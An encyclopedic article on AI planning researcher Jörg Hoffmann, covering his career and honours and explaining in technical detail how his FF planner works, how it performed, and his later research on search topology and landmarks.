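# Jörg Hoffmann: from the FF planner to Saarland University and DFKI

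## Hoffmann's career, posts and honours

Jörg Hoffmann is a German computer scientist who works on AI planning, which uses a formal model of actions to find a sequence of them that leads from an initial state to a goal. He is a professor at Saarland University in Saarbrücken, where he heads the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence group. He is best known for Fast-Forward (FF), a planner he started in his doctoral thesis. In 2000, FF won the fully automated track of the International Planning Competition (IPC), where research groups run their planners on the same tasks. His main interest has since moved to action policies, which are functions (often neural networks) that pick the next action in each state, and to ways of assessing whether these policies are trustworthy.

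### What a planner does

A small delivery task introduces the vocabulary. There are two places, A and B. A truck is at A, and a package at B has to get to A.

To give this problem to a planner, we first list the five facts that can be true or false: truck at A, truck at B, package at A, package at B, and package in truck. A *state* is the set of facts that hold at a given moment, so the initial state is {truck at A, package at B}. The goal is a condition on states, here just "package at A", so the truck can end up anywhere.

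An *action* consists of three lists of facts. The *precondition* has to hold before the action can happen, the *add list* holds the facts that the action makes true, and the *delete list* holds the facts that it makes false. These are the four actions that matter here (a full model would also allow loading at A and unloading at B):

| Action | Precondition | Add list | Delete list |
|---|---|---|---|
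| Drive from A to B | truck at A | truck at B | truck at A |
| Load at B | truck at B, package at B | package in truck | package at B |
| Drive from B to A | truck at B | truck at A | truck at B |
| Unload at A | truck at A, package in truck | package at A | package in truck |

If the precondition of an action *a* holds in state *s*, applying *a* gives the next state (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*), which is *s* with the deleted facts removed and then the added facts put in. A *plan* is a sequence of actions in which each action is possible when its turn comes and the goal is true at the end. The table, read from top to bottom, gives a plan of four actions, and no shorter plan exists.

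The truck can be in two places and the package in three (A, B or the truck), so this task has only six states and can be solved without a computer. With *n* packages there are 2·3ⁿ states, which is 118,098 for ten packages and about seven billion for twenty, although each package adds only a few lines to the task description.

In general there is no way around this growth that works for every task. Deciding whether a task has any plan at all is PSPACE-complete, even in the bare language of the table, where actions are nothing but lists of facts. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes, and the PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest ones in that class. Some tasks even have a shortest plan that is exponentially longer than their description. (Let the facts be the digits of a binary counter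 and the actions the steps of counting.)

Delivery with one roomy truck is much easier. A person sees at once that the packages can be delivered one at a time, in four actions each, without interfering with each other. A planner starts with only the lists of facts, because the same program is supposed to handle trucks, elevators and production lines. Álvaro Torralba, a frequent co-author of Hoffmann's, described this aim to AIhub as building general, "domain-independent" solvers. The practical question is how a program can detect on its own that a task is easy.

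Most of the answers in Hoffmann's work involve a *heuristic*, a function that estimates how far a state is from the goal. A crude one counts the goal facts that are still false. In the delivery task, its value stays at 1 while the truck drives to B, loads the package and drives back, and drops to 0 only with the last action. The true distances before each action are 4, 3, 2 and 1, so this heuristic gives the planner no guidance for three of the four steps. A good heuristic has to give much better guidance and still be quick to compute, since the planner evaluates it for every state it looks at.

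### Freiburg

Hoffmann was building planners before he had a doctorate. *Prof. Dr. Jörg Hoffmann*, the CV on his group's website, describes IPP as a planning tool he implemented as a student, "nowadays largely outdated". IPP uses the Graphplan algorithm, which works out layer by layer which facts might be reachable and then searches that structure for a plan. *The AIPS-98 Planning Competition* (Long, Kautz and colleagues, 2000) lists Jana Koehler, Michael Brenner, Hoffmann and Frank Rittinger as the IPP team at the first planning competition in 1998. IPP won the track for ADL, a richer language than STRIPS, the one in the table above. An ADL precondition can be any first-order formula, such as "every package in the truck has a label", while STRIPS only allows a list of facts.

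Hoffmann took his doctorate at the University of Freiburg in 2002 under Bernhard Nebel, who has held a chair there since 1996. Springer published the thesis the next year as *Utilizing Problem Structure in Planning: A Local Search Approach* (Hoffmann, 2003). It won the award for the best European dissertation in AI from the European Coordinating Committee for Artificial Intelligence, now the European Association for Artificial Intelligence (EurAI). According to EurAI's *2002 AI Dissertation Award*, the prize was a certificate and 1,500 euros, including travel to the ceremony.

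Hoffmann later moved to Saarland University in Saarbrücken, where his supervisor, Nebel, had received his doctorate in 1989 under Wolfgang Wahlster. Wahlster later ran the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), where Nebel also worked for part of the time before 1993. DFKI's *Professor Wahlster als einer der 10 prägenden Köpfe der deutschen KI-Forschung ausgezeichnet* (2019) reports that the German Informatics Society chose Wahlster as one of the ten people who shaped the history of AI in Germany.

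### From postdoc to professor

Hoffmann had worked in Saarbrücken before. According to *Jörg Hoffmann 0001*, his entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, he was at the Max Planck Institute for Computer Science there from 2004 to 2006 and at Cornell University in 2006. The number in the entry's title distinguishes him from six namesakes. He then moved to the Semantic Technology Institute at the University of Innsbruck. He says in *Prof. Dr. Jörg Hoffmann*, a short biography for the learning platform KI-Campus, that he obtained his habilitation there, the qualification for a professorship in German-speaking countries. In 2008 he joined SAP Research in Karlsruhe, the software company's research arm.

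Hoffmann's posts at Innsbruck and SAP took him partly away from planning. He was technical coordinator of SWING, an EU project on making web services for geographical data work together, which, judging by its subject, belongs to this period. But composing web services is close to planning, because each service needs certain inputs and provides certain outputs, and someone has to find a sequence of services that delivers the result.

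In 2009 Hoffmann went to Nancy as a Directeur de Recherche, a senior research rank, at INRIA, the French national institute for computer science. The French research agency ANR also gave him a Chaire d'Excellence grant. His proposal was one of 15 it accepted in a nationwide call open to all scientific disciplines. He has been a professor at Saarland University since 2012. Around the time he moved there, he became a consultant to Core Security, a company that used planning software to test its customers' networks for weaknesses.

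The German Research Foundation (DFG) has funded much of his work since then. The DFG's *Professor Dr. Jörg Hoffmann* lists two completed grants of his own for planning methods and a longer series of projects within large joint centres. Some of these projects differ considerably from classical planning. Hoffmann describes in *Jörg Hoffmann* how one project, on language, uses planning methods to generate short but clear building instructions for the game Minecraft.

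The group has become large, and 11 of the 85 papers accepted at the 2022 International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling (ICAPS), the field's main conference, had an author from it. Hoffmann told the Saarland Informatics Campus, the umbrella for computer science in Saarbrücken, that no group had previously had more than six. The campus's *Saarbrücken AI research celebrates international successes* (2022) lists him on seven of the eleven papers; other members of the group published the remaining four. dblp lists 41 journal articles and 168 conference papers by Hoffmann up to 2025.

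### The DFKI affiliation

Hoffmann also uses the title "DFKI Affiliate Professor". DFKI is a non-profit public-private partnership founded in 1988. Its *Company Profile* lists its main sites as Kaiserslautern, Saarbrücken, Bremen, Lower Saxony and Darmstadt, and describes its work as application-oriented basic research that leads to prototypes and product functions.

Hoffmann's DFKI title seems to mean that he is associated with the centre alongside his university chair, rather than employed there. DFKI's *Our professors* lists "employed and affiliated professors" together, with Hoffmann under Saarbrücken, and his title puts him among the affiliated ones. Other Saarland professors have closer ties to DFKI. When Saarland University (2026) announced that it had appointed Roland Aydin, who works on AI for materials science, it said that he would also be a "bridge professor" and a head of research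 at DFKI. Hoffmann's CV lists no such role, and the group it says he heads belongs to the university.

### Offices

At Saarland he was dean of studies of the Faculty for Mathematics and Informatics from April 2016 to March 2018. From April 2020 to March 2022 he headed the Informatics department and was vice-dean of the faculty.

Most of Hoffmann's posts outside the university have been in the planning community. He co-chaired the planning competition in 2004, four years after FF won it. He also co-chaired the ICAPS conference in 2010 and 2020, and served on its executive council from 2010 to 2016. His post with the widest reach was probably program co-chair of AAAI 2012, since that conference covers all of AI and its program chairs oversee the selection of papers. He is an associate editor of *Artificial Intelligence* and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (JAIR).

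Hoffmann's smaller roles reflect his research interests. He lists workshops on planning heuristics in 2007, 2009 and 2011, on explainable planning from 2019, and on reliable planning with learned components from 2022. He was still co-chairing this last series in 2026.

### Honours

Hoffmann's list of awards runs to several dozen entries, among them best-paper prizes, competition results, awards for reviewing and two teaching awards from the computer science students in Saarbrücken. A few of them carry more weight than the rest. In 2005 he and Nebel received the IJCAI-JAIR Best Paper Prize, which goes to a paper in JAIR. ICAPS has twice given him its Influential Paper Award, in 2013 and 2026, both times with co-authors and for work that came after the first version of FF. These awards look back over a decade or more, so they are better evidence of use by other researchers than a prize handed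 out in the year of publication. (At the 2013 award lecture he sang a song about the paper's subject.)

In 2021 he became a fellow of two learned societies. The first was the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the US-based society that runs the conference of the same name. Its members make nominations each February, and a committee of fellows decides. AAAI elected Hoffmann for his work on planning and neighbouring fields, and its citation highlights "the design and analysis of heuristic functions" and other search methods. Besides building fast planners, he has spent years studying why they are fast, and on which tasks. Saarland Informatics Campus' *Computer scientist Jörg Hoffmann receives international award for his contribution to AI* credits him with making planning systems much faster and helping to identify the exact conditions under which the methods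 succeed or fail. By the campus's count, he was one of only five scientists working in Germany to have received the honour since 1990.

The campus also explained planning to its readers with the example of a program that learns chess without a human teacher. This example is misleading for the work that AAAI honoured, because FF searches using the rules of the task it is given and does not learn.

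EurAI followed in July 2021. Its fellowship, which began in 1999, is open to at most 3% of the members of its member societies, according to EurAI's *Call for Nominations*. The letters of recommendation, which the campus quoted in *Jörg Hoffmann appointed Fellow of the European Association for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), call him "one of the world leaders in the area of AI planning" and credit him with theory, working systems and applications alike. People write such letters to get a candidate elected, so the superlative should be taken with some salt, though the range they describe fits his publications. (Hoffmann's group dates both fellowships to 2022 on its news page, Saarland University's *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence (FAI) Group*, but AAAI lists him among the fellows of 2021 and the campus announced the EurAI fellowship on 13 July of that year.)

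Jörg Siekmann and Wolfgang Wahlster, both of DFKI, were the only researchers in Saarbrücken to become EurAI fellows before him. Wahlster also became the first AAAI fellow there, in 1993.

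## How the FF planner works and how it performed

FF builds on two earlier planners, Graphplan and HSP. Graphplan is the algorithm behind Hoffmann's student planner IPP. *Fast Planning Through Planning Graph Analysis* (Blum and Furst, 1997) describes how it uses layers of facts and actions, called a "planning graph", to find a plan with the fewest possible time steps or report that no plan exists. HSP, by Blai Bonet and Héctor Geffner, searches forward from the initial state and computes its own heuristic from the action lists. According to *Planning as heuristic search* (Bonet and Geffner, 2001), HSP showed in the 1998 competition that planners of this kind could compete with the best ones based on Graphplan or on logical satisfiability. FF takes its forward search and its way of simplifying the task from HSP, and runs Graphplan on the simplified task at every state it evaluates.

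### Ignoring the delete lists

The simplification is the delete relaxation. A task consists of a set of actions *O*, an initial state *I* and a goal *G*. Its delete relaxation has the same *I* and *G*, but every action (pre, add, del) in *O* becomes (pre, add, ∅). Applying an action *a* in state *s* then gives *s* ∪ add(*a*), so every fact stays true once achieved. A relaxed plan is a plan for this simplified task.

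After a relaxed drive from A to B, the truck is in both places. The delivery task therefore has a relaxed plan of three actions (drive to B, load, unload at A), one fewer than the real plan, which also includes the drive back to A. Hoffmann gives a more extreme example in *FF*, a short article for *AI Magazine*. The Towers of Hanoi puzzle with *n* discs has a relaxed plan of *n* steps, although the real solution takes 2ⁿ − 1.

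The length of a shortest relaxed plan, h+, never overestimates the real distance to the goal. But computing it is NP-hard, which makes it too slow to repeat at every state, so HSP and FF both approximate it.

HSP gives each fact a weight. A fact that is true in the current state has weight 0. The weight of any other fact *f* is

weight(*f*) = 1 + min Σ weight(*p*),

where the sum runs over the preconditions *p* of an action and the minimum over all actions that add *f*. HSP's estimate for the state is the sum of the weights of the goals. This is quick, but it treats facts as if the planner had to achieve each of them separately.

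*The FF Planning System* (Hoffmann and Nebel, 2001) shows the problem with a small example. No fact is true at the start, and the goals are G1 and G2. One action achieves P and has no precondition. A second action needs P and achieves G1, and a third needs P and achieves G2. P has weight 1 and each goal has weight 2, so HSP's estimate is 4. The real distance is 3, since both goals can use the same P.

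FF avoids the double counting by extracting a relaxed plan. It first builds the planning graph forwards. Layer 0 contains the facts of the current state, and each later layer adds every fact that the actions applicable so far can achieve, until all the goals appear. In the example, P appears in layer 1 and both goals in layer 2.

FF then works backwards from the last layer. For each goal, it selects an action in the preceding layer that achieves the goal, and adds the action's preconditions as new goals at the layers where they first appeared. If several actions achieve the goal, FF selects the one whose preconditions have the lowest sum of layer numbers. It doesn't select another action for a fact that an already selected action achieves. In the example, FF selects the actions for G1 and G2, which both need P, and selects the action for P only once. The heuristic value is the number of selected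 actions, which here is 3, the correct value.

On an ordinary task, Graphplan has to track actions that interfere with each other, and its backward pass may have to undo earlier choices. Interference comes from delete lists, which the relaxation ignores, so on the relaxed task the first choice always works and one backward pass is enough. Each layer must also add at least one new action, so there cannot be more layers than actions. The whole computation therefore takes polynomial time. However, the relaxed plan is not always a shortest one, so FF's value can be higher than h+.

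In the delivery task, FF's values along the real plan are 3, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Only the first is wrong, by one step. These values guide the search much better than counting unachieved goals did.

### Searching with relaxed plans

The relaxed plan also gives FF a hint about what to do next. Let G₁(*s*) be the set of facts that the backward pass needed at layer 1, starting from state *s*. The helpful actions are

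H(*s*) = {*a* : pre(*a*) ⊆ *s* and add(*a*) ∩ G₁(*s*) ≠ ∅},

the applicable actions that achieve at least one of these facts. Suppose that the truck is at B with the package on board. A full model of the task allows it to drive to A or to unload the package again at B. The relaxed plan first needs "truck at A", so only driving is helpful.

Hoffmann and Nebel found that keeping only the actions in the relaxed plan was too strict. In Blocksworld, where a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks, the arm might be holding block C when the goal is to put A on B. It has to let go of C first. In the relaxation it makes no difference whether C goes on the table, on A or on B, so the relaxed plan may well put C on A or B, where it would be in the way. All three actions free the arm, so FF counts them all as helpful, and putting C on the table remains available.

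FF's search method is enforced hill-climbing. From the current state, FF runs a breadth-first search through helpful actions until it finds a state with a lower heuristic value. It adds the path to that state to its plan and starts again from there. In the delivery task, the only possible first action leaves the value at 3. FF searches one step further, finds that loading the package lowers the value to 2, and adds both actions to its plan. The remaining two steps each lower the value immediately.

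FF never takes back a commitment, which is a problem if it runs into a dead end. Without helpful actions, enforced hill-climbing provably solves every task that has no dead ends. But deciding whether a task has any is PSPACE-complete, just like planning itself, and the restriction to helpful actions can remove all solutions even from a task without dead ends. If enforced hill-climbing fails, FF throws away everything it has done and starts again with greedy best-first search, which always continues from the state with the lowest heuristic value found so far and considers all actions. This search is complete: given enough time and memory, it finds a plan if there is one. (Hoffmann's magazine article names weighted A* as the fallback, but the journal paper and his FF page at Saarland University both describe greedy best-first search.)

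Two further techniques deal with the order of goals. If FF has just achieved a goal and the new relaxed plan contains an action that would delete it, FF treats the goal as achieved too early and discards the state. The "goal agenda", adapted from work by Jana Koehler, sorts the goals into groups before the search and gives them to the planner one group after another. FF switches off both techniques in the fallback search.

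### The 2000 competition

In the 2000 competition, which FF won, each planner had half an hour per task on a 500 MHz Pentium III with 1 GB of memory. The elevator tasks instead ran on slightly slower machines at the conference. The tasks came from five domains, which are families of tasks with the same types of actions. The organisers compared the runtimes of planners that guarantee shortest plans with those of planners that accept any plan. This helped FF, which accepts any plan.

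FF's clearest success was in Schedule, where the planner assigns objects to machines that work on them. According to Hoffmann and Nebel, FF was faster than the other planners by many orders of magnitude, apparently because of helpful actions. On one large task, FF looked at 637 states. These had 523,030 successors, but only 7,663, about 1.5%, came from helpful actions. FF's plans in Schedule were on average 16% longer than the shortest possible ones.

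FF did less well in Blocksworld, where it solved about two thirds of the harder tasks while a planner named System-R solved all of them. When FF found a plan, it was usually quick. On one task it took 1.27 seconds, compared with 892 seconds for System-R. FF's distance estimates are poor in this domain, and when the arm holds a block, nearly every place to put it counts as helpful. FF's results depended mostly on the two goal-ordering techniques. These sometimes led it to build stacks that it later had to take apart, and when too many blocks were stacked this way, it could not recover.

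In the solitaire game Freecell, a planner named STAN was usually fastest, with FF second. But only FF solved any tasks of the size people play, and it solved four out of five. It often had to use its fallback search, because enforced hill-climbing often reached positions in which no card could move.

The results in the other two domains were closer than the overall win suggests. In Logistics, which involves trucks and airplanes, several planners had similar times, with FF and Mips slightly ahead. On the full version of the elevator domain, FF was the fastest of three planners, but its plans were on average 11% longer than those of IPP and PropPlan, which found provably shortest plans.

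### What made FF faster than HSP

Hoffmann and Nebel write that people at the competition kept asking them why FF did so much better than the closely related HSP. To find out, they wrote a program with a switch for each of three differences: FF's distance estimate, enforced hill-climbing and helpful actions. The program was FF's base version, without goal ordering or the fallback search, when all three were on, and imitated the 1998 version of HSP when all three were off. They ran all eight configurations on 939 tasks from 20 domains, with a limit of 150 seconds per task.

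These are the average times in seconds for six of the domains, where an unsolved task counts as 150:

| Domain | HSP imitation | FF's estimate only | Enforced hill-climbing only | Helpful actions only | Both search techniques, HSP's estimate | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | 135.5 | 131.1 | 143.6 | 77.6 | 12.2 | 13.8 |
| Logistics | 79.3 | 102.1 | 79.8 | 36.9 | 10.2 | 11.9 |
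| Grid | 138.1 | 119.5 | 115.1 | 115.0 | 18.7 | 11.7 |
| Blocksworld (four operators) | 0.6 | 8.8 | 80.0 | 1.2 | 25.2 | 40.7 |
| Briefcaseworld | 16.4 | 5.8 | 66.5 | 150.0 | 150.0 | 150.0 |
| Bulldozer | 4.5 | 3.2 | 31.0 | 81.9 | 128.4 | 141.0 |

Most of the speed came from combining enforced hill-climbing with helpful actions. Helpful actions significantly improved running time in about three quarters of the domains, whatever the other settings. Enforced hill-climbing on its own worsened performance almost as often as it improved it, but with helpful actions it significantly improved performance in 16 of the 20 domains and worsened it in only one. Enforced hill-climbing uses breadth-first search, in which the work grows exponentially with depth, so considering fewer successors per state saves an exponential amount of work. In ordinary hill-climbing, it only saves some work at each step of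 the path.

FF's distance estimate mattered less. It improved running time significantly in eight to ten domains, depending on the other settings, but often only by a small factor. It made a real difference in Gripper, for example, where a robot with two grippers carries balls from one room to another. If the robot holds one ball and at least four are left in the room, HSP's estimate favours leaving at once over picking up a second ball, because it counts the trip separately for every ball. FF's estimate favours picking up the second ball, which also gives shorter plans.

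Restricting search to helpful actions can fail, as it does in Briefcaseworld and Bulldozer. In Briefcaseworld, the planner has to distribute objects using a briefcase, and everything inside moves with it. In the relaxation, a moved object also remains at its old location, so there is never a reason to take it out of the briefcase. Relaxed plans therefore never include taking objects out, and FF discards those actions even though it needs them. All four configurations with helpful actions hit the time limit on average. The complete FF still solved Briefcaseworld tasks with 11 objects in under a second, presumably because its fallback search considers every action.

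In the table's Blocksworld results, however, the HSP imitation was far faster than FF's base version, which is further evidence that FF relied on goal ordering there. The imitation was fairly faithful. On 12 domains that the original HSP could also handle, the two HSP versions solved the same tasks in all but four.

### Where FF fails

In the Mystery domain, trucks deliver packages with limited fuel. If an important truck runs out, the task may become unsolvable, and enforced hill-climbing cannot backtrack. Unpop, an earlier planner by Drew McDermott, solved 17 of the 30 Mystery tasks from the 1998 competition, and FF solved 13. Eleven of the 30 have no solution. In the related Mprime domain, Unpop solved three tasks that FF missed. Hoffmann and Nebel tried many ways of randomising FF's search, but on the tasks it had missed, the search always reached a dead end. The fallback search ran out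 of memory on the larger of these tasks.

FF did even worse on random satisfiability (SAT) problems, where the task is to find truth values for a set of variables that make every clause in a list true. Hoffmann and Nebel translated hard instances with 5 to 30 variables into planning tasks. FF solved the small ones and only two of the bigger ones, while IPP and Blackbox, a planner that uses SAT methods itself, did much better. In the relaxation a variable can be both true and false, which removes all the conflicts that make SAT hard. As a result, FF's heuristic does little more than count the variables that still need a value.

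Both failures fit Hoffmann and Nebel's explanation of FF's success. In almost all the benchmark domains of the time, a domain-specific algorithm can find some plan in polynomial time, and they think FF exploits this simplicity. They also acknowledge that they designed the search and pruning by watching how FF behaved on eight domains, which introduced "a bias towards the examples used for testing during development".

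This bias cannot explain the whole competition result, since Schedule, Freecell and the elevator domain were not among those eight. But it is a good reason not to expect FF to be as fast on tasks with a different structure. Hoffmann and Nebel did not see this as a serious defect. They thought that no planner would work well on everything a planning language can express, and that researchers should aim at tasks that people find easy.

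### FF in later planners

Later planners mostly kept FF's heuristic and helpful actions but replaced its search. The most influential is probably Fast Downward, which won the classical track of the 2004 competition. Malte Helmert, also at Freiburg, describes it in *The Fast Downward Planning System* (Helmert, 2006). Fast Downward's own heuristic works quite differently from FF's, but the planner can use both at once, with a separate queue of states for each. It also keeps extra queues for states that helpful actions lead to, and takes states from all the queues in turn. This way the search favours helpful actions but can still reach solutions that need other actions.

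Helmert compared the planners on 550 tasks from the first three competitions, with five minutes for each. FF left 32 unsolved. Fast Downward with both heuristics also left 32 unsolved, but this fell to 22 when it gave priority to helpful actions and their counterparts from its own heuristic. This version's lead over FF depends on the Mystery domain, where it left no tasks unsolved and FF left 12. Helmert counted proving a task unsolvable as a success, so the lead may reflect better detection of unsolvable tasks more than better plan finding. In Depot, which includes a Blocksworld-like subproblem, FF did better, leaving 3 tasks unsolved to Fast Downward's 8. Helmert thinks one reason is that Fast Downward doesn't order goals.

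LAMA, another successful planner, combines FF's heuristic with one based on landmarks, which are facts that every plan has to make true at some point. *The LAMA Planner* (Richter and Westphal, 2010) notes that FF ignores all but the helpful actions until this restricted search fails. LAMA considers the other actions too, but gives the queues for helpful actions a large bonus whenever the search makes progress. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) still used a version of LAMA as the classical baseline for language models.

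FF's heuristic is also a standard baseline by itself. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, call its Fast Downward implementation "a cornerstone of most of the state-of-the-art planners". They had language models write a separate heuristic for each of eight domains. DeepSeek R1's heuristics solved 373 of 720 tasks in a Python planner. FF's heuristic solved 243 in the same planner and 295 in Fast Downward's much faster C++ code. Unlike the generated heuristics, FF's works on any domain without change.

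In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, Gestrin and Seipp (2026) had language models write heuristics for arbitrary domains by repeatedly modifying programs and keeping the best. They tested these on 720 tasks with plain greedy best-first search, which uses neither enforced hill-climbing nor helpful actions. With this search, HSP's older sum of weights solved 352 tasks and FF's heuristic 350. In the comparison by Corrêa and colleagues, the sum was ahead by 324 to 295. These results agree with the 2001 experiments, in which FF's search and pruning contributed more to its performance than its heuristic did.

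The best of the new heuristics, a version of FF's, solved 368 tasks. It extracts a relaxed plan and adds penalties, for example when several actions in that plan change the same variable. The models started from a heuristic with almost no information and were not shown FF's code during the run, so Gestrin and Seipp conclude that the models had memorised the algorithm.

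## Planning research after FF

FF did very well in some domains and badly in others, so Hoffmann wanted to know when it helps to ignore delete lists. He first measured the state spaces of benchmark tasks in *Local Search Topology in Planning Benchmarks* (Hoffmann, 2001). In the second half of his thesis, he tried to prove the patterns he had found. He published the fullest version in *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works* (Hoffmann, 2005), which covers 30 domains, including all those from the first four planning competitions. Much of his later planning research deals with domains where ignoring delete lists gives a planner misleading guidance.

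### Hills, benches and local minima

The analysis uses h+, the length of a shortest relaxed plan, instead of FF's approximation of it. We can picture each state as a point on a map, with h+ as its height and the goal states at height 0. A planner tries to move downhill. An *exit* is a state from which a single action leads lower, and the *exit distance* of a state is the number of actions to the nearest exit at the same height. The planner is on a *bench* if it can reach an exit without changing height, and in a *local minimum* if every route to an exit goes uphill first.

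In the delivery task, h+ stays at 3 when the truck drives to B and falls to 2 when it loads the package. The initial state is therefore on a bench with exit distance 1, and none of the task's six states is in a local minimum.

h+ guides search less well in Blocksworld. Suppose the robot arm holds block C, B is on A, and the goal is to have B on the table and C on B. The only shortest plan begins by putting C on the table, which raises h+ from 3 to 4. The relaxed plan stacks C on B immediately and moves B afterwards, since in the relaxation the top of B stays clear even with C on it. A planner that stacks C on B stays at height 3, and its only possible next action is to pick C up again. To rebuild a stack of *n* blocks on top of another block, the planner has to take the whole stack apart before it reaches a lower value, so the exit distance has no upper limit.

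### Which benchmarks are easy

Hoffmann sorted the 30 domains by their dead ends and exit distances. In six of them, a state can be a dead end even though it still has a relaxed plan, so h+ gives no warning. Of the remaining 24 domains, 17 have a fixed limit on the exit distance from local minima, which holds however large the task is, and 13 of these have no local minima at all. Twelve of the 17 also have a fixed limit for benches. These are some of the results:

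| Domain | Dead ends that h+ misses | Largest exit distance from a local minimum | Largest exit distance from a bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | none | no local minima | 1 |
| Tireworld (changing flat tyres) | none | no local minima | 6 |
| Schedule | none | 5 | 5 |
| Towers of Hanoi | none | no local minima | no limit |
| Blocksworld with a robot arm | none | no limit | no limit |
| Mystery | yes | no limit | no limit |

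The twelve domains with both limits are the ones that suit FF's search. If the depth of each breadth-first search in enforced hill-climbing has a fixed limit, the whole search takes polynomial time, provided the h+ values are given.

In Logistics, h+ has no local minima because it never rises along a shortest plan. If *a* is the first action of a shortest plan from some state, then some shortest relaxed plan also contains *a*. For example, a shortest plan drives somewhere only to pick up or drop off a package, and the relaxed plan has to go there too. If the rest of the relaxed plan still works after *a* is applied, h+ has fallen by one. Otherwise, *a* has deleted something that the rest needs. Replacing *a* with the action that undoes it restores everything *a* deleted without making the relaxed plan longer, so h+ does not rise. In the delivery task, "drive to A" replaces "drive to B" once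 the truck is at B, and the length stays at 3.

In a shortest plan, loading or unloading a package always lowers h+, because no later action in the relaxed plan depends on the package being where it was. Only moving a vehicle can leave h+ unchanged. If *d* is the largest distance between two locations, a shortest plan has to load or unload something after at most *d* moves, so a better state is at most *d* + 1 actions away. In the benchmark version of Logistics, trucks and airplanes reach any of their locations in one move, so a better state is at most two actions away. A planner that only counts unachieved goals may have to look 12 actions ahead.

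This argument depends on two-way roads and unlimited fuel. Suppose a truck at a fork has one package for each of two one-way branches. The relaxed plan takes both branches. A real truck that takes one may then need a long detour to reach the other, so the fork can be a local minimum. In Mystery, the relaxed plan never uses up fuel, so h+ can stay finite when the real truck is already stranded.

FF does not compute h+, so these results may not carry over to it. The results on dead ends provably do, because FF's value is infinite in exactly the same states as h+. To test the rest, Hoffmann sampled states from random tasks in 20 domains. In 11 of the 13 domains that have no local minima under h+, he found almost no states from which FF's value had to rise on the way to the goal. The exceptions were Hanoi and Grid, a domain in which a robot carries keys across a grid with locked positions. In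 some groups of Grid tasks, up to 62.4% of the sampled states were of this kind.

The classification also fits FF's performance. FF excels in 11 of the 12 easiest domains, and the twelfth, a version of the dining philosophers problem, has an unusually high limit of 31. But this may be partly because the benchmarks were simple. Hoffmann noticed that the same 12 domains have fixed limits, although larger ones, when a planner just counts unachieved goals. He regards this as a coincidence, and gives the counterexample of path-finding in a graph, where h+ is perfect and goal counting can be arbitrarily bad. He writes that he and his colleagues had invented enforced hill-climbing before they knew that so many benchmarks favoured it, and that the result surprised them.

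### TorchLight

The full proofs for these domains fill a 138-page technical report, and each new domain needs a new proof. Hoffmann's early attempt to automate the work took exponential time and succeeded only in what he later called "arguably the two most simplistic planning benchmarks in existence". In *Analyzing Search Topology Without Running Any Search*, Hoffmann (2011) presented TorchLight, a much faster tool.

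TorchLight describes a task with variables that can have several values, rather than true-or-false facts. The delivery task has two variables, the truck's position (A or B) and the package's position (A, B or in the truck). The tool then builds a *causal graph*, with an arrow from one variable to another if changing the second can require a particular value of the first. The delivery task has only one arrow, from the truck to the package, because loading and unloading depend on where the truck is. In Blocksworld with a robot arm, the arrows form cycles.

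Hoffmann's basic theorem is that a task has no local minima under h+ if each action changes only one variable, the causal graph has no cycles, and every change of a variable can be reversed without new conditions. As in the proof for Logistics, the planner can move the supporting variables into place and replace their moves in the relaxed plan with the reverse moves. Logistics is the only benchmark the basic theorem covers, so TorchLight uses more general conditions. It can also examine individual states, which lets it provide information about a task that has some local minima.

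No fast tool of this kind can catch every case, because deciding whether a task has a local minimum is PSPACE-complete. Hoffmann tested TorchLight on 1,160 tasks from 37 domains. It proved that every task in four domains, including Logistics, has no local minima. Its approximate analysis samples states and gives no guarantee, but it separated easy domains from hard ones fairly well. It classified 100% of sampled states as free of local minima in Gripper, 39% in Mystery and 30% in Blocksworld with an arm.

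In some domains, the rate clearly did not match the presence or absence of local minima. Hanoi has none, but its rate was 0% because the reason for their absence is peculiar to that puzzle. The rate was 100% in Driverlog, where trucks need drivers, even though deep local minima exist there. Hoffmann's explanation is that the competition tasks rarely lead into them.

A simpler method did about as well at this sorting. It starts one round of enforced hill-climbing from each sampled state and checks whether the search reaches a lower value without going uphill. Hoffmann acknowledges that the results were similarly informative even with a limit of one second per search. TorchLight's two remaining advantages are that it can prove that a task has no local minima and can point to the action effects that may be causing local minima.

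### Numbers and uncertainty

Hoffmann's CV names four extensions of FF's method to tasks that lists of facts cannot describe well. We can illustrate these extensions by changing the delivery task.

Metric-FF, which Hoffmann presented in 2002, handles numeric quantities, such as the fuel level of a truck that uses one unit per drive. It first rewrites the task so that a higher number is never a disadvantage, and its relaxation then ignores decreases. In the relaxed task, a truck with enough fuel for any single drive can therefore make any number of drives. FF's relaxation ignores fuel use in Mystery in the same way.

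Now suppose the package may be at B or a third place, C, and the planner cannot find out which. The plan has to work in both cases, for example by visiting both places and loading whatever is there. Conformant-FF, by Hoffmann and Ronen Brafman, looks for such plans. The number of possible situations can grow exponentially with the number of unknown facts, so Conformant-FF doesn't list them. It stores only the actions taken so far and uses logical reasoning to work out which facts must hold after them. The paper on Conformant-FF won the best paper award at ICAPS 2004. Hoffmann and Brafman also received an honourable mention for the conference's Influential Paper Award in 2017.

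If the driver can look around on arrival, the plan can branch, loading the package if it is at B and otherwise going on to C. The two researchers built Contingent-FF for these tasks. Probabilistic-FF, which Hoffmann developed with Carmel Domshlak, adds probabilities, such as a 90% chance that the package is at B. A plan then only has to succeed with a required probability. If that probability is 80%, the truck can skip C.

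These planners extended FF's approach to more kinds of tasks but still relied on its relaxation. The next three ideas concern the information that the relaxation loses.

### Landmarks

In the delivery task, "truck at B", "package in truck" and "package at A" are all landmarks, because each must be true at some point in every plan. Hoffmann worked on landmarks with Julie Porteous and Laura Sebastia, and their 2001 paper won the ICAPS Influential Paper Award in 2013.

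The delete relaxation provides a quick test for landmarks. If a fact is false at the start and no relaxed plan exists once all actions that add it are removed, then no real plan exists without those actions either, so the fact is a landmark. For example, the truck cannot load the package without driving from A to B, even in the relaxation. The test misses the truck's return to A, though, because "truck at A" is true from the start and the relaxation never makes it false.

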